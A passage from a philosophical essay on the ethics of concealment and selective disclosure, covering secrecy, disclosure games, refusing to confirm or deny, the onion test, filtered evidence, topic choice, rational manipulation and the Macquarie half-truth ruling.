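Mahon agrees that a person can stay silent *in order to* deceive. If I don't tell you that I spent the weekend at a concert in London, so that you will think I was working on our presentation, I am not just keeping a secret but also trying to deceive you. His formal definition of keeping a secret doesn't exclude this case because it doesn't mention what the speaker hopes the listener will believe instead, so we have to check separately whether the speaker intends to deceive.

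### Do secrets need a justification?

Bok thought that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. Mahon takes this to be the usual view among moral philosophers, who see lying and keeping secrets as different in kind. He suggests that they differ in degree. On the position he calls HARSH, both are wrong unless justified, but keeping a secret needs less justification. He adds that the justification could be extremely weak, so HARSH may not be very strict.

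His argument starts with two friends at a conference in New York, who are discussing what to do with a free afternoon. One of them knows that a new art gallery has opened which the other would enjoy, and doesn't mention it. Mahon thinks that this is arguably wrong, but not because of the harm. If he had overheard a stranger having the same conversation and hadn't interrupted, she would have missed the gallery too, and it isn't clear that he would have wronged her. He locates the wrong elsewhere:

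1. The speaker believes that the information is relevant to the conversation.
2. If their positions were reversed, he would rationally want the listener to tell him.
3. Both of them have to rely on other people for information, and in this respect they are equals.
4. So in keeping it to himself, he treats the listener as less deserving than he is, for no better reason than that he is himself.

The reasoning borrows from Immanuel Kant's case against lying, although Kant himself defended secrets.

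The obvious objection is that many secrets seem acceptable. People plan surprise parties, expectant parents don't reveal the baby's sex, academic journals hide reviewers' names, and voters hide their ballots. Mahon accepts all of these, but replies that each has a justification, such as kindness, mutual benefit or a reasonable wish for privacy, and that somebody must be able to give it.

That reply doesn't work for several of his examples, because the second step is false in them. A voter doesn't usually want other people to tell him how they voted. Parents who keep their baby's sex to themselves may be happy for their friends to do the same. These people aren't claiming a privilege, so the argument doesn't show that they have done anything that needs excusing. Mahon could answer that their willingness to accept the same treatment is what justifies their secrecy. He and Bok would then disagree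 about little except whether to call such secrets innocent or excused.

The argument does work against secrets that a person would resent others keeping from them. A dealer who hides a slipping gearbox would be furious if a wholesaler hid the same fault from him. Imagining the positions reversed is a better guide here than the intention to conceal, because the dealer and the voter both intend to conceal something.

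Fallis defends a stricter view than Mahon's. In *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* (2017), he treats deception as one of several ways to make a person ignorant. His example is James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, who told Congress that the National Security Agency wasn't collecting data on millions of Americans. Clapper tried to keep the public ignorant of the surveillance by getting people to believe it wasn't happening. According to Mahon, Fallis thinks that keeping someone ignorant by silence is arguably as bad as deceiving her, because both manipulate what she believes and therefore what she does.

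Mahon objects that this can't distinguish a man who doesn't tell a stranger on a plane about his tumour from one who doesn't tell his children. Fallis can partly answer this, because he distinguishes not intending to mention something from intending that someone not know it. Most passengers don't care whether the stranger finds out. But a very private man might turn his hospital letter face down so that she can't read it. He intends her not to know, and he still does her no wrong. So Mahon's objection seems right. The man has the same intention towards the stranger as towards his children, but he owes his children an openness that he doesn't owe her.

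In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) holds that you keep someone in the dark about a claim if and only if you intentionally cause her not to have a true belief in it. He thinks earlier writers, including Bok, Carson and Mahon, were wrong to define the idea by the methods people use, such as withholding. His definition covers Clapper, a person who won't reveal her password to a hacker, and one who writes her diary in code. It sensibly describes the result all three want, but we have to look at their methods to tell which of them is honest.

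### Is concealing a way of lying?

The psychologist Paul Ekman, who studies how people detect deceit, goes further than any of these philosophers and calls concealment a kind of lie. The Paul Ekman Group's *The common lies of concealment and falsification* defines a lie as a deliberate attempt to mislead someone who hasn't asked to be misled and has had no notice of it. A liar can do this by falsifying (presenting false information as true) or just by concealing. His examples of concealment include a doctor who doesn't tell a patient that his illness is terminal, a husband who doesn't mention that he spent his lunch hour in a motel with his wife's best friend, and a policeman who doesn't tell a suspect that a hidden microphone is recording his talk with his lawyer.

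Philosophers who keep to the traditional definition answer that a lie requires a statement, and none of these people makes one. If Ekman were right, lying would be the same as intentionally deceiving, and English would need a new word for what Clapper did. The disagreement is partly about the word "lie", but Ekman's argument also has a gap. He defines a lie by the intention to *mislead*, but supports his examples by pointing out that the concealers withheld information deliberately. Someone can deliberately withhold information without wanting to mislead anyone, as the voter does.

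His examples are convincing mainly because the listener already has a false belief, or soon will. The suspect assumes he is alone with his lawyer, as the law entitles him to be, the wife assumes her husband had an ordinary lunch, and the patient who hears nothing alarming from his doctor concludes that nothing alarming has turned up. By the definitions used here, the three concealers intend to mislead if they want the listener to keep believing this, and we can see what is wrong with that without calling them liars.

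Ekman's exceptions are more useful than his definition of lying. He doesn't count a husband's silence about an affair as a lie if the couple agreed to an open marriage in which neither mentions affairs unless asked. He also doesn't count a doctor's silence as a lie if the patient asked not to hear bad news. In *Season 2, Episode 18 “Headlock”*, the Paul Ekman Group's commentary on a television drama, he gives diplomacy as another exception. Diplomats expect their counterparts to hide a great deal, but one who says something false breaks the unwritten rules and permanently loses his credibility. In all these cases, the listener knows that the other person might be hiding something, so she doesn't take silence as good news.

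In *To Say the Least*, the linguist Marta Dynel argues that deceptive withholding works by breaking Grice's first maxim of quantity. The listener assumes that the speaker has said enough, and so infers something the speaker believes is false. The open marriage is different because the husband and wife have suspended the maxim. Dynel also thinks that supposed cases of withholding are really lies when they use words on a scale of quantity. The flatmate who admitted to eating three cupcakes when she had eaten all six seems to be an example.

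According to Ekman, people who have a choice prefer concealing to falsifying, because they don't have to invent a story or remember it later. They also feel less guilty, and may tell themselves that the other person really knows and would rather not hear. If the truth comes out, they can say that they forgot or had been about to mention it. But these advantages last only until somebody asks. If a wife asks her husband why she couldn't reach him at lunchtime, Ekman thinks he must either falsify or tell the truth.

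The husband's third option is to refuse to answer. He would remain honest, but replying "I'd rather not say where I was" would not protect his secret.

### Why silence gives things away

People with good news seldom refuse to share it, so a refusal suggests bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both turned this idea into a theory. Milgrom imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and whose commission rises with the amount he sells. In effect, he has to follow the wizard's code: he can hide any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer will see a demonstration or because of truth-in-advertising laws.

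In a simplified version, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each seller knows his own product's quality and can prove it, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If buyers read nothing into silence, they will value a silent seller's product at the average, 50.
2. Every seller whose quality is above 50 then does better by revealing it.
3. The sellers who are still silent have qualities from 0 to 50, so buyers who realize this will value silence at 25.
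4. Now everyone above 25 reveals his quality, and the value of silence falls to 12.5.

The same reasoning lowers it to 6.25, then to about 3, and on towards 0. Only the seller with the worst possible product has no reason to speak. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because she assumes that a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The seller's best response is to disclose everything, because hiding the truth would make her think even worse of his product. He informs her even though he has no wish to improve anyone's beliefs for their own sake.

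If markets worked like this, nobody could conceal a product's quality by keeping quiet. But this result depends on strong assumptions, and it changes a good deal when one of them fails.

The first is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose instead that a seller has to pay 10 for a certificate. Then sellers with quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller has the lowest quality. Buyers pay a silent seller 10, the average of the qualities from 0 to 20, so a seller at exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether he stays silent or pays for the certificate.

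Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. If a fifth of sellers don't know how good their products are, and buyers can't tell which ones, buyers will value a silent seller's product at about 31. Sellers who know that their quality is below 31, like the man with the slipping gearbox, then benefit from keeping quiet, because the ignorant sellers' products average 50 and raise what buyers expect from a silent seller.

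Finally, buyers have to follow the argument. Suppose half of them are naive and still value a silent seller's product at 50, while the other half are sceptical and reason correctly. Sellers whose products are worth less than about 33 will then stay silent. The sceptical buyers value these products at 17, which is right on average, but the naive ones pay 50 for them.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are as sceptical as the theory requires. In a simple laboratory game, a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed only favourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they said they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

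The senders in this experiment had a fairly good idea of how receivers would react, and they withheld information roughly in line with that, not just because they were reluctant to share bad news. The game's conditions were also about as favourable to scepticism as they get, since the receivers knew that the sender had something to disclose. A buyer who doesn't know what to ask about will presumably do worse.

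A seller who wants to conceal something honestly can stay silent with a naive buyer. She still expects a quality of 50, as she did before she met him, so he has concealed the truth without changing her belief. A sceptical buyer learns a lot from the same silence. To keep a secret from her, he needs her to believe that he might well have been silent even if he had nothing to hide.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

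One way to do this is to refuse to answer a question whatever the truth is. People on LessWrong call it Glomarization, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency would neither confirm nor deny having records about it. Similarly, if a navy always refuses to say whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons, its refusal about one submarine doesn't reveal whether that one is. The listener stays at *h0*, and nobody has told her anything false.

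The policy works only if the speaker also refuses when he has nothing to hide. Take again the friend who thinks it 1% likely that a man spent last night hiding a fugitive, and suppose that he would certainly refuse to answer if it were true. When he does refuse, her conclusion depends on what he does on ordinary nights:

| How often he refuses when he has nothing to hide | Her credence that he was hiding someone, after he refuses |
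|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 5% of the time | 17% |
| Half the time | 2% |
| Always | 1% |

Even to keep her suspicion from more than doubling, he has to refuse to say what he did on half of the nights when he stayed at home. He has to do the same for everything else she might ask about, which is why Yudkowsky, in *Meta-Honesty*, doubted that anyone could follow such a policy for every question.

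Yudkowsky thinks that refusing to answer works well for small, well-defined topics. A listener will usually understand someone who says that he has a consistent policy of not discussing which submarines carry nuclear weapons, or whether he wrote a particular anonymous book. Yudkowsky also suggests an easier way to protect people who are discussing the situations in which they would lie. The speaker announces that he may be about to pick a random number, and that if it comes up zero, he will act more evasively than usual even though he has nothing to hide. The listener then can't be sure whether an evasive answer means that the speaker is hiding something.

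A policy of refusing to answer can hurt innocent people. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Dumbledore asks Harry Potter whether he took part in a prison break. Harry says he has to refuse consistently to confirm or deny it, but that the version of him who wasn't involved would really like to know what has happened. An innocent Harry gives up the chance to clear himself so that a guilty Harry's refusal wouldn't give him away. People may accept this for questions that rarely matter to them, but a man whose wife wrongly suspects him of an affair will want to deny it.

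A policy of always refusing to answer certain questions is least useful when a murderer is at the door. The Gestapo officers in Yudkowsky's attic example won't know that the householder has long refused to answer such questions, and telling them won't help.

Consistency also can't make the officers less suspicious than they were when they arrived. Suppose they know about the householder's policy and are certain he follows it. If they came thinking it 10% likely that someone was in the attic, they still think so after his refusal. A search takes only ten minutes, so a 10% chance is enough for them to search. To prevent that, the householder needs to lower their credence, and if someone is in the attic, he can do that only by misleading them. In Yudkowsky's own version of the scene, an officer who has read about meta-honesty listens to a long, ingenious refusal and then sends his men to search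 the attic.

### The onion test

A listener may not mind that someone keeps ordinary secrets, but she may mind a great deal if she later finds out that the truth is quite different from what she had pictured. Messinger and Critch proposed a test for this in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* (2022). They think of a person or an organization as having layers, which others see as they become friends or gain seniority. Each layer should hide what is inside it without misleading people about it. People who reach the next layer will learn new facts, but they shouldn't be shocked by the *kind* of thing they find.

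A man who says, "I usually treat my health information as private," and later tells a friend that he has gout and diabetes has concealed his illnesses honestly. If he later reveals that he also deals in cocaine, and apologizes for not warning her that he is private about his crimes too, he has not concealed the dealing honestly. Someone who asks, "Is it OK if I take notes on our conversation?" and then uses the notes to mock the other person in a group chat with 12 people, some of whom know her, has also concealed his intentions dishonestly. He could have been honest by adding that he would like to share his unfiltered thoughts with some colleagues later.

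Andrew Critch, who came up with the idea, thinks the test is necessary because politeness leads people to remove whatever might cause offence from their outer layer and keep it in deeper layers. A signpost such as the remark about health corrects for this. Acquaintances may otherwise assume that a man who never mentions his health is fine, but once they hear the remark, they know that his silence could mean anything. The agreement in Ekman's open marriage and the navy's policy have the same effect. Critch says he has used the model since 2008 and hasn't lied since.

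Glomarization, the refusal to confirm or deny, is meant to hide whether there is a secret, whereas a signpost shows the listener roughly where the secrets are. A car seller who says, "There are things about this car's history that I won't go into," passes the onion test, although admitting this will probably lose them the sale.

The test also goes beyond the speaker's intentions, because whether the listener would be shocked depends on her expectations and on what he conveyed. If everyone ran mocking group chats, nobody would need to warn anyone about them. Messinger and Critch also mention the illusion of transparency. People tend to think they have made themselves clearer than they have, so a speaker with no wish to mislead can fail the test. This makes it a reasonable standard of care to add to a rule about intentions. For example, Mary would fail the test if she never meant John to think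 she hadn't seen Valentino but couldn't be bothered to correct him.

One reader thought the cocaine dealer was a bad example, because the dealer's remark about health has nothing to do with his business and people generally expect others to keep illegal activity private. The reader suggested someone who doesn't tell his partners that he has a sexually transmitted disease. That is a better example, because a partner is likely to take his silence to mean that he doesn't have one. The objection also shows that the test is ambiguous. The dealer's friend may be shocked that he sells cocaine but not surprised that he kept it quiet, and it isn't obvious which reaction should count.

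Another reader asked about information that is dangerous to spread. Someone suggested announcing in advance that one withholds anything the world would be worse off for knowing. A third reader found this arrogant and patronizing, and pointed out that it doesn't tell the listener what sort of thing to expect, which was supposed to be the purpose of a signpost. This limits the use of signposts, because a vague enough one covers everything. For example, a man could tell all his acquaintances that he keeps some things to himself and use that to hide a cocaine business.

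A reader who had watched consultants at work raised the case of one who is hired by managers to fix a minor problem and discovers that the managers are the problem. The consultant may have to leave or try to change the organization covertly. A consultant who does the latter fails the onion test, since the managers would certainly be shocked to learn what the consultant was doing. Whether that is a fault in the consultant or in the test depends on how much one thinks the managers deserve to know.

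Chana Messinger doesn't treat the idea as a complete approach to honesty. She uses it mainly to look back over what she has said and ask what would shock people. She expects that refusing to answer won't be enough in some situations, and that people who focus on integrity will, unless they are very skilled, reveal that a secret exists when they don't want to. A signpost can't protect a secret whose existence must be hidden. The family with someone in the attic can't tell visitors that there are parts of the house they don't discuss, and a woman planning a surprise party can't warn her husband that she is being private about Saturday. The woman passes the test without a signpost only because her husband already knows that people who love him might hide that sort of thing.

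## When does selective emphasis mislead?

Everybody who describes anything leaves most of it out. A woman doesn't tell her husband everything that happened at work, and a seller doesn't list every fact he knows about a car. So selecting what to say can't be dishonest in itself. But a speaker can pick true and relevant facts that together give a very wrong impression.

### Five heads out of ten

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. A man tosses it ten times and gets five heads and five tails. He tells a listener about the five heads and doesn't mention the tails.

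If she thinks he tossed the coin only five times, her credence that it is weighted rises from 50% to about 91%. A weighted coin is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as a fair one to produce each head, so five heads multiply the odds by 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5. The full record also includes five tails, and a weighted coin is only 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as likely to produce each of those. Together, the ten tosses multiply the odds by 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.107, which would put her credence at about 10%.

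If she knows that he made ten tosses and reports only the heads, she can still get the right answer, because five reported heads mean that the other five tosses were tails.

| What the listener believes about the report | Her credence that the coin is weighted |
|---|---|
| He made five tosses and reported them all | 91% |
| He made ten, and chose which five to report before seeing any | 91% |
| He reports only heads, and is equally likely to have made five tosses or ten | 56% |
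| He reports only heads, and made ten tosses | 10% |

He says the same thing in every row. His report misleads her only if she is wrong about how he chose what to report, so whether he intends to mislead her depends on what he thinks she believes about that choice. If he expects her to assume he has told her about every toss, he is trying to bring her credence to 91% when his own is 10%. If he has already explained his rule and the number of tosses, the same report informs her.

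Unfounded suspicion can do as much damage as misplaced trust. Suppose he tossed the coin only five times, got five heads and reported them all. A listener who wrongly suspects that he is hiding five tails will assign a probability of 10% when she should assign 91%.

### Filtered evidence

People on LessWrong call evidence "filtered" when somebody has selected it because it supports or opposes a claim. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If he would have reported those three tosses whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports all the heads and only the heads, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. So a listener should consider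 both what the reported fact implies and how likely the speaker was to report it, given how he chooses what to say.

Yudkowsky considers a "clever arguer" hired by the owner of box B to persuade you that the box contains a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave out whatever he likes. He points out that box B has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to be stamped blue. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who examines the signs first and then writes down her estimate. Unlike her estimate, which depends on what the boxes are like, his conclusion depends only on which owner paid more.

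The stamp is still evidence, even if the man pointing at it isn't impartial. Yudkowsky says in a comment that a listener's confidence should start at 50% and rise with each point the arguer makes, because each one rules out the possibility that he had less to say. It should drop sharply when he stops, because the listener learns that he has nothing more.

A weak case from a selective speaker can therefore be evidence against his claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an analysis on Gwern.net, suggests that this may explain some of the "backfire effect", in which people who hear arguments against their view come to hold it more strongly. This reaction makes sense if the listener expected better arguments, though psychologists usually treat it as irrational. In the first coin example, a listener who knows the rule and the number of tosses should think the coin is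 probably weighted only if she hears of at least seven heads. Hearing of five lowers her credence from 50% to 10%, even though every toss the speaker mentions favours the weighted coin.

Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss anything unwelcome. People who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually know the subject and their own side's best points already. The opponent's selectivity gives them no reason to think there are further points in their favour, so they still have to deal with the fact he raised. Someone hearing one side of an unfamiliar question should be much more careful. Courts deal with this by hearing two biased advocates, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but less well for questions with many sides.

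Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, worries more about listeners who don't know that the evidence has been filtered. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 10,000 tosses will produce about 100 tails. A reporter whom everyone believes to be impartial could report only those tails, one after another, until her audience was sure that the coin nearly always lands tails.

If only one reporter did this, her reports would stand out, but social pressure can make a whole community select in the same direction. Davis imagines a city run by a faction called the Greens, where a third of all facts seem to favour the Greens, a third seem to favour their rivals, the Blues, and a third are neutral. The Greens punish anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones. A person who reports facts as they come will mention Blue and Green facts equally often, and so will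 look like a Blue.

Davis estimates the cost by supposing that nine facts bear on a decision, three of each kind, and that the decision is better the more evenly people discuss them. (He measures evenness by entropy, which is highest when every fact gets equal attention.)

- If people discuss all nine equally, the score is 3.17.
- If they suppress all the Blue facts, it is 2.58.
- If each person reports three Green facts, three neutral ones and a single Blue one, and different people pick different Blue ones, it is 3.03.

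So the cautious truth-tellers do much better than the partisans, but their listeners still hear too little about the Blue facts. Davis made up the assumptions behind this result, and he notes that choosing them to suit his conclusion would be the fault he is complaining about. He says that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", and his partial remedy is for people to tell others how they are filtering the facts, if they can do so without being punished.

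*Algorithms of Deception!* (2019) describes a reporter who doesn't realize he is filtering what he reports. Out of 1,600 events, 800 are ones, 400 are twos, 300 are threes and 100 are fours. The reporter mentions every four but only a fifth of the rest, so his listener hears of 100 fours and 300 other events. She concludes that fours make up 25% of events, when the true figure is about 6%, and her plans fail. When she accuses him of lying, he sincerely replies that everything he reported happened.

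If she had known his rule, she could have multiplied the other 300 by five to get the right figure. Knowing the rule wouldn't have been enough with another of Davis's reporters, who mentions every event but describes both ones and fours as "oneorfour". His listener assumes that half of the 900 events described this way were fours, which puts fours at 28%. Even if she learns what he is doing, she can't tell how many were fours, though she will know not to rely on her estimate.

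Davis suggests that deception is communication that systematically makes a listener's predictions worse, regardless of what the speaker is aware of. By the definitions used here, the sincere reporter doesn't deceive the listener, because he isn't trying to give her a false belief. But she needs as much protection from him as from a cheat. One reader proposed that she ask each reporter whether she could work out the frequency of fours from his reports. If he said yes, he would be either lying or too incompetent to rely on.

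### Choosing the topic

A speaker can also mislead by choosing what to talk about. *Deception by topic choice* (Cross, 2021) gives the example of a driver who asks her passenger where the nearest fuel station is. He tells her it is two kilometres ahead on the left, and she drives straight past it. When he asks why she didn't stop, she replies that she never said she would.

Cross calls this importance misrepresentation. When a topic is important only if the world is a certain way, discussing it spreads the belief that the world is that way. The driver's question mattered only if she meant to stop soon, and she didn't. Her question contained no false claim, unlike a father's question "Did you keep your promise to tidy your room?" when his son never promised. The son can't answer yes or no without seeming to admit that he made the promise.

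The passenger finds out about his mistake within minutes. Cross thinks that such mistakes last longer when the assumptions behind a topic are hard to see. His example is a 2004 speech in which the comedian Bill Cosby blamed poor parenting for the number of young African Americans in prison. Better parenting might well have kept some of them out of prison, so the claim isn't simply false. But Cross argues that dwelling on it made parenting look like the main cause, ahead of police racism and poverty.

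Leaving out a topic can also mislead readers. Cross reads the philosopher Charles Mills as arguing that Western philosophers, by writing so little about racism, gave the impression that it was a minor part of Western history. Readers may conclude that there wasn't much to write about when almost the whole profession writes about other things, though a single philosopher who does so misleads nobody. Outsiders would similarly draw the wrong conclusion from what Davis's Greens don't mention.

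For Cross, whether emphasis misleads depends on its effect on the audience. Philosophers may work on a topic because it helps them to publish, while their readers assume that it matters to humanity. This is importance misrepresentation even though nobody meant to mislead. Cross doesn't claim that it is always wrong. By the definitions used here, a driver who asked her question idly has misled her passenger without deceiving him. If she asked it so that he would expect a break and stop complaining, she intended to mislead him.

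One objection to Cross's account is that people often discuss things out of curiosity. Cross replies that their listeners may not know that, and that what makes people curious is hard to separate from what they think is important. Another objection is that some topics, such as curing cancer, seem important everywhere. Cross replies that even the importance of a cure depends on facts about the disease, and that finding one might not be a high priority during a genocidal war. A third is that his account would condemn anyone who discussed anything but the most important topic. He answers that listeners don't expect speakers to be so single-minded. He concedes that audiences differ in what they find important, which can make it hard to tell whether a topic has misled them.

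There is another difficulty in the words "important only if", because few topics are important for just one reason. The driver might have wanted a landmark, or a toilet on the way back. Her question made it more likely that she wanted to stop, but didn't imply it. Suppose the passenger thought there was a 10% chance that she wanted to stop, and that she would ask about fuel half the time if she did and 1% of the time if she didn't. His credence should rise to

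(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

This treats her choice of topic like the choice of which tosses to report. It also explains why a newspaper's topics mislead some readers more than others. A reader who knows that editors prefer rare events won't conclude from a week of plane-crash stories that flying has become dangerous.

### Burying the important fact

A speaker can also hide something by talking a lot. Kant said in his lectures on ethics that people who talk freely but prudently keep secrets even better than quiet people do, because they always have something else to bring up. Mahon adds that people can deceive by being candid about a great deal without pointing out which part matters.

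His example is the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In late 2000 Jonathan Weil, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, began examining its accounts by reading documents Enron had published. Weil later told the writer Malcolm Gladwell, "There was no dispute about the numbers." The disagreement was over how to interpret them.

If a company puts a damaging fact on page 900 of a true 1,000-page report, an investor who has time to read only 50 pages, picked at random, has a 5% chance of seeing it. If the managers chose that page because they expected her to miss it, their intention is the same as if they had left the fact out. Yet the company has done nothing wrong by the literal-truth test, and it can even claim to have concealed nothing.

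Long and difficult accounts don't prove that a company meant to hide something, since complicated businesses produce complicated accounts. We learn more by comparing how the company presents different kinds of news. If it explains its profits in plain English on the first page and its debts in a footnote that only an accountant could follow, the complexity of the business is a poor explanation for the difference.

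Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, similarly holds that a speaker suppresses evidence if she mentions it only in the fine print in order to hide it. He doesn't object to a speaker who gives the most prominence to the points she thinks matter most. An observer may find these cases hard to tell apart, because emphasizing one fact always makes the others less prominent. The difference depends on whether the speaker would be content for the listener to notice the less prominent facts.

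### Hiding evidence for a conclusion one believes

Breakey is mainly concerned with a speaker who has better motives than Enron's managers. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be mistaken, so she doesn't mention them.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

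1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of something.
2. She sincerely thinks that it is true and that the reasons support it.
3. She knows of true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out in case it misleads him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Anna means to inform Bob about the conclusion and conceal the evidence, since she wants to bring his belief closer to her own. The coin example shows why this might seem reasonable. Suppose the man who got five heads and five tails had earlier seen a maker's certificate, since lost, that made him think the odds were 1,000 to 1 that the coin was weighted. The ten tosses lower those odds to about 107 to 1, so he is still 99% sure. He expects the listener to ignore a certificate she can't see. If he reports all ten tosses, her confidence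 that the coin is weighted will fall to 10%, but if he reports only the heads, it will rise to 91%, much closer to his own 99%.

Breakey thinks doing this is usually wrong because it fails to respect the listener's autonomy. First, Bob presumably wants to make up his mind using everything he would consider relevant, so he hasn't agreed to Anna's method. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", since it works only if Bob doesn't know about it. Second, Anna replaces Bob's judgement of the evidence with her own. Third, any decisions Bob makes because of his new belief are less fully his own.

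He adds some practical objections. Anna may be wrong, and by keeping the evidence from Bob she loses the chance to find out. People also tend to overrate their own reasoning and underrate other people's, so they will too readily think such manipulation is justified. Even if Anna is right, Bob's belief won't be secure. When somebody tells the coin listener about the five tails, her confidence will drop from 91% to 10%, and she will probably stop trusting the man who hid them, even about the certificate.

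Stephen John argues that climate scientists may have good reason to hide some of their ordinary working practices. He thinks the public has an idealized picture of science, in which nobody is dogmatic or excludes data, so seeing how scientists really work can make people doubt well-supported claims, such as that the planet is warming. Breakey replies that hiding these practices treats people's beliefs as instruments and, following John, that it can strengthen the idealized picture that leads to the doubt. The second point seems right to me as a practical matter, though it wouldn't persuade someone who needed the public to accept one urgent truth immediately.

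As a third option, the man with the coin can report all ten tosses, describe the certificate, and explain why he gives it more weight than the tosses. She may still disagree with him about what the evidence shows, but she will know what the evidence is.

Anna may also intend something worse than informing and concealing. Breakey observes that persuaders usually present their case as thorough and frank, because that makes them more convincing. If Anna does this, she also wants Bob to believe falsely that she knows of no serious evidence against her view. She intends to inform him about her conclusion and to mislead him about the state of the evidence. The intention test gives a reason to object to this that doesn't rely on autonomy. If she doesn't pretend to be giving him the whole case, it is harder to say what she has done wrong.

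Breakey's fifth condition excludes many ordinary cases of one-sided argument. People know that lawyers, salespeople and politicians are arguing for a side, and anyone in a bitter quarrel can see that the other person isn't trying to help. A scientist needn't mention conspiracy theories, because nobody should expect her to. Breakey also excuses a speaker who runs out of time or leaves out something she knows the listener already knows. He thinks the concern about autonomy is much weaker with children, and that teachers may leave out facts that would only confuse them. He allows that a rare emergency might justify manipulating an adult.

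The difficult cases are those where the speaker and the audience have different ideas of the speaker's role. A newspaper columnist may think everyone knows she argues for one side, while some readers expect her to be fair. A patient may expect his doctor to mention anything that could affect his decision, while the doctor thinks her job is to recommend the best treatment. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect him to advise you as a friend when he is treating you as a customer.

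### Half-truths and pure omissions

American courts have to decide when leaving something out amounts to securities fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored large quantities of a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. The company didn't discuss the rule in its public filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were giving up storage space, partly because the market for the oil was declining. Its share price fell by about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued.

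Moab relied on Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule that forbids making false statements or leaving out facts needed to keep one's other statements from being misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to a child telling them that he had dessert. In the coin example, reporting only the heads is a half-truth, while never mentioning the coin would be a pure omission.

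A separate regulation required companies to disclose known trends that were likely to affect their business. Moab argued that investors know this, and so take silence to mean that there is no such trend. This is quite a plausible account of how people reason, and it resembles the argument that buyers should be suspicious of a silent seller. But the Court replied that accepting Moab's argument would in effect delete the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a law about fraud into one about disclosure. It added that Congress had made companies liable for pure omissions in the documents they file when they first register securities for sale.

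The Court's distinction depends on what a company said, regardless of its intentions. Managers who stay silent so that investors will keep believing something false intend to mislead, but this part of the rule makes them liable only if their silence makes one of their statements misleading. As with the perjury rule in *Bronston*, the law leaves some dishonest people alone to have a clearer boundary. Fallis classes half-truths with other deceptive omissions and thinks they can all be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies. This view is compatible with the Court's decision, which was about what one rule prohibits.

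### Three tests for a selection

The cases so far suggest three ways to tell an honest selection from a dishonest one. One is to ask whether the listener reasonably expected a fuller account. This explains why a barrister may leave out the other side's evidence but Anna may not. The expectation must be reasonable because some listeners expect too much. Breakey describes a man who can't tell science from pseudoscience, and who feels manipulated whenever a scientist doesn't discuss the things he thinks are relevant. Oddly, this test also implies that people can make their selections more honest by becoming known for selecting. Such a reputation does make their selections less deceptive, but if everyone had one, listeners would learn very little.

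Another test is whether the speaker fully answers the question under discussion, meaning the question the participants are trying to answer at that point in the conversation. The five heads fully answer whether the coin can land heads at all, but a listener who wants to know whether it is weighted also needs to hear about the tails. This fits Mahon's use of Grice, in which a speaker should give the information that the current purposes of the exchange require. But the test doesn't catch speakers who mislead people by choosing the question, as Cross's driver did. It also doesn't catch the company that buried a fact on page 900, since the answer was in the report.

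The last test, Breakey's sunlight test, can be phrased as whether the speaker would mind if the listener knew how he had chosen what to say. The man who reports only heads would mind, because the listener's credence would fall from 91% to 10%. A teacher who picks the clearest examples wouldn't mind, and neither would a widow giving a eulogy, who knows that everybody expects her to dwell on her husband's good qualities. She might be upset if a guest described his drinking, but that would reveal *what* she left out, and the test is only about how she chose.

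| Case | Did the listener reasonably expect a fuller account? | Did the speaker leave out something that bears on the question? | Would he mind her knowing how he chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only heads to a trusting listener | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A barrister's closing speech | No | Yes | No |
| Burying a fact on page 900 so that nobody reads it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna's case to Bob | Yes | Yes, in Bob's view | Yes |
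| The sincere reporter who mentions every four | Yes | Yes | No |

The sunlight test is the best guide to intention, because a speaker whose plan depends on the listener not knowing his method has a reason to hide it. But the test can also count against someone who is only keeping a secret. A woman planning a surprise party would mind if her husband knew she was leaving out anything to do with Saturday, because that would give away the party, yet few people would call her dishonest. A person with an embarrassing illness may be in the same position.

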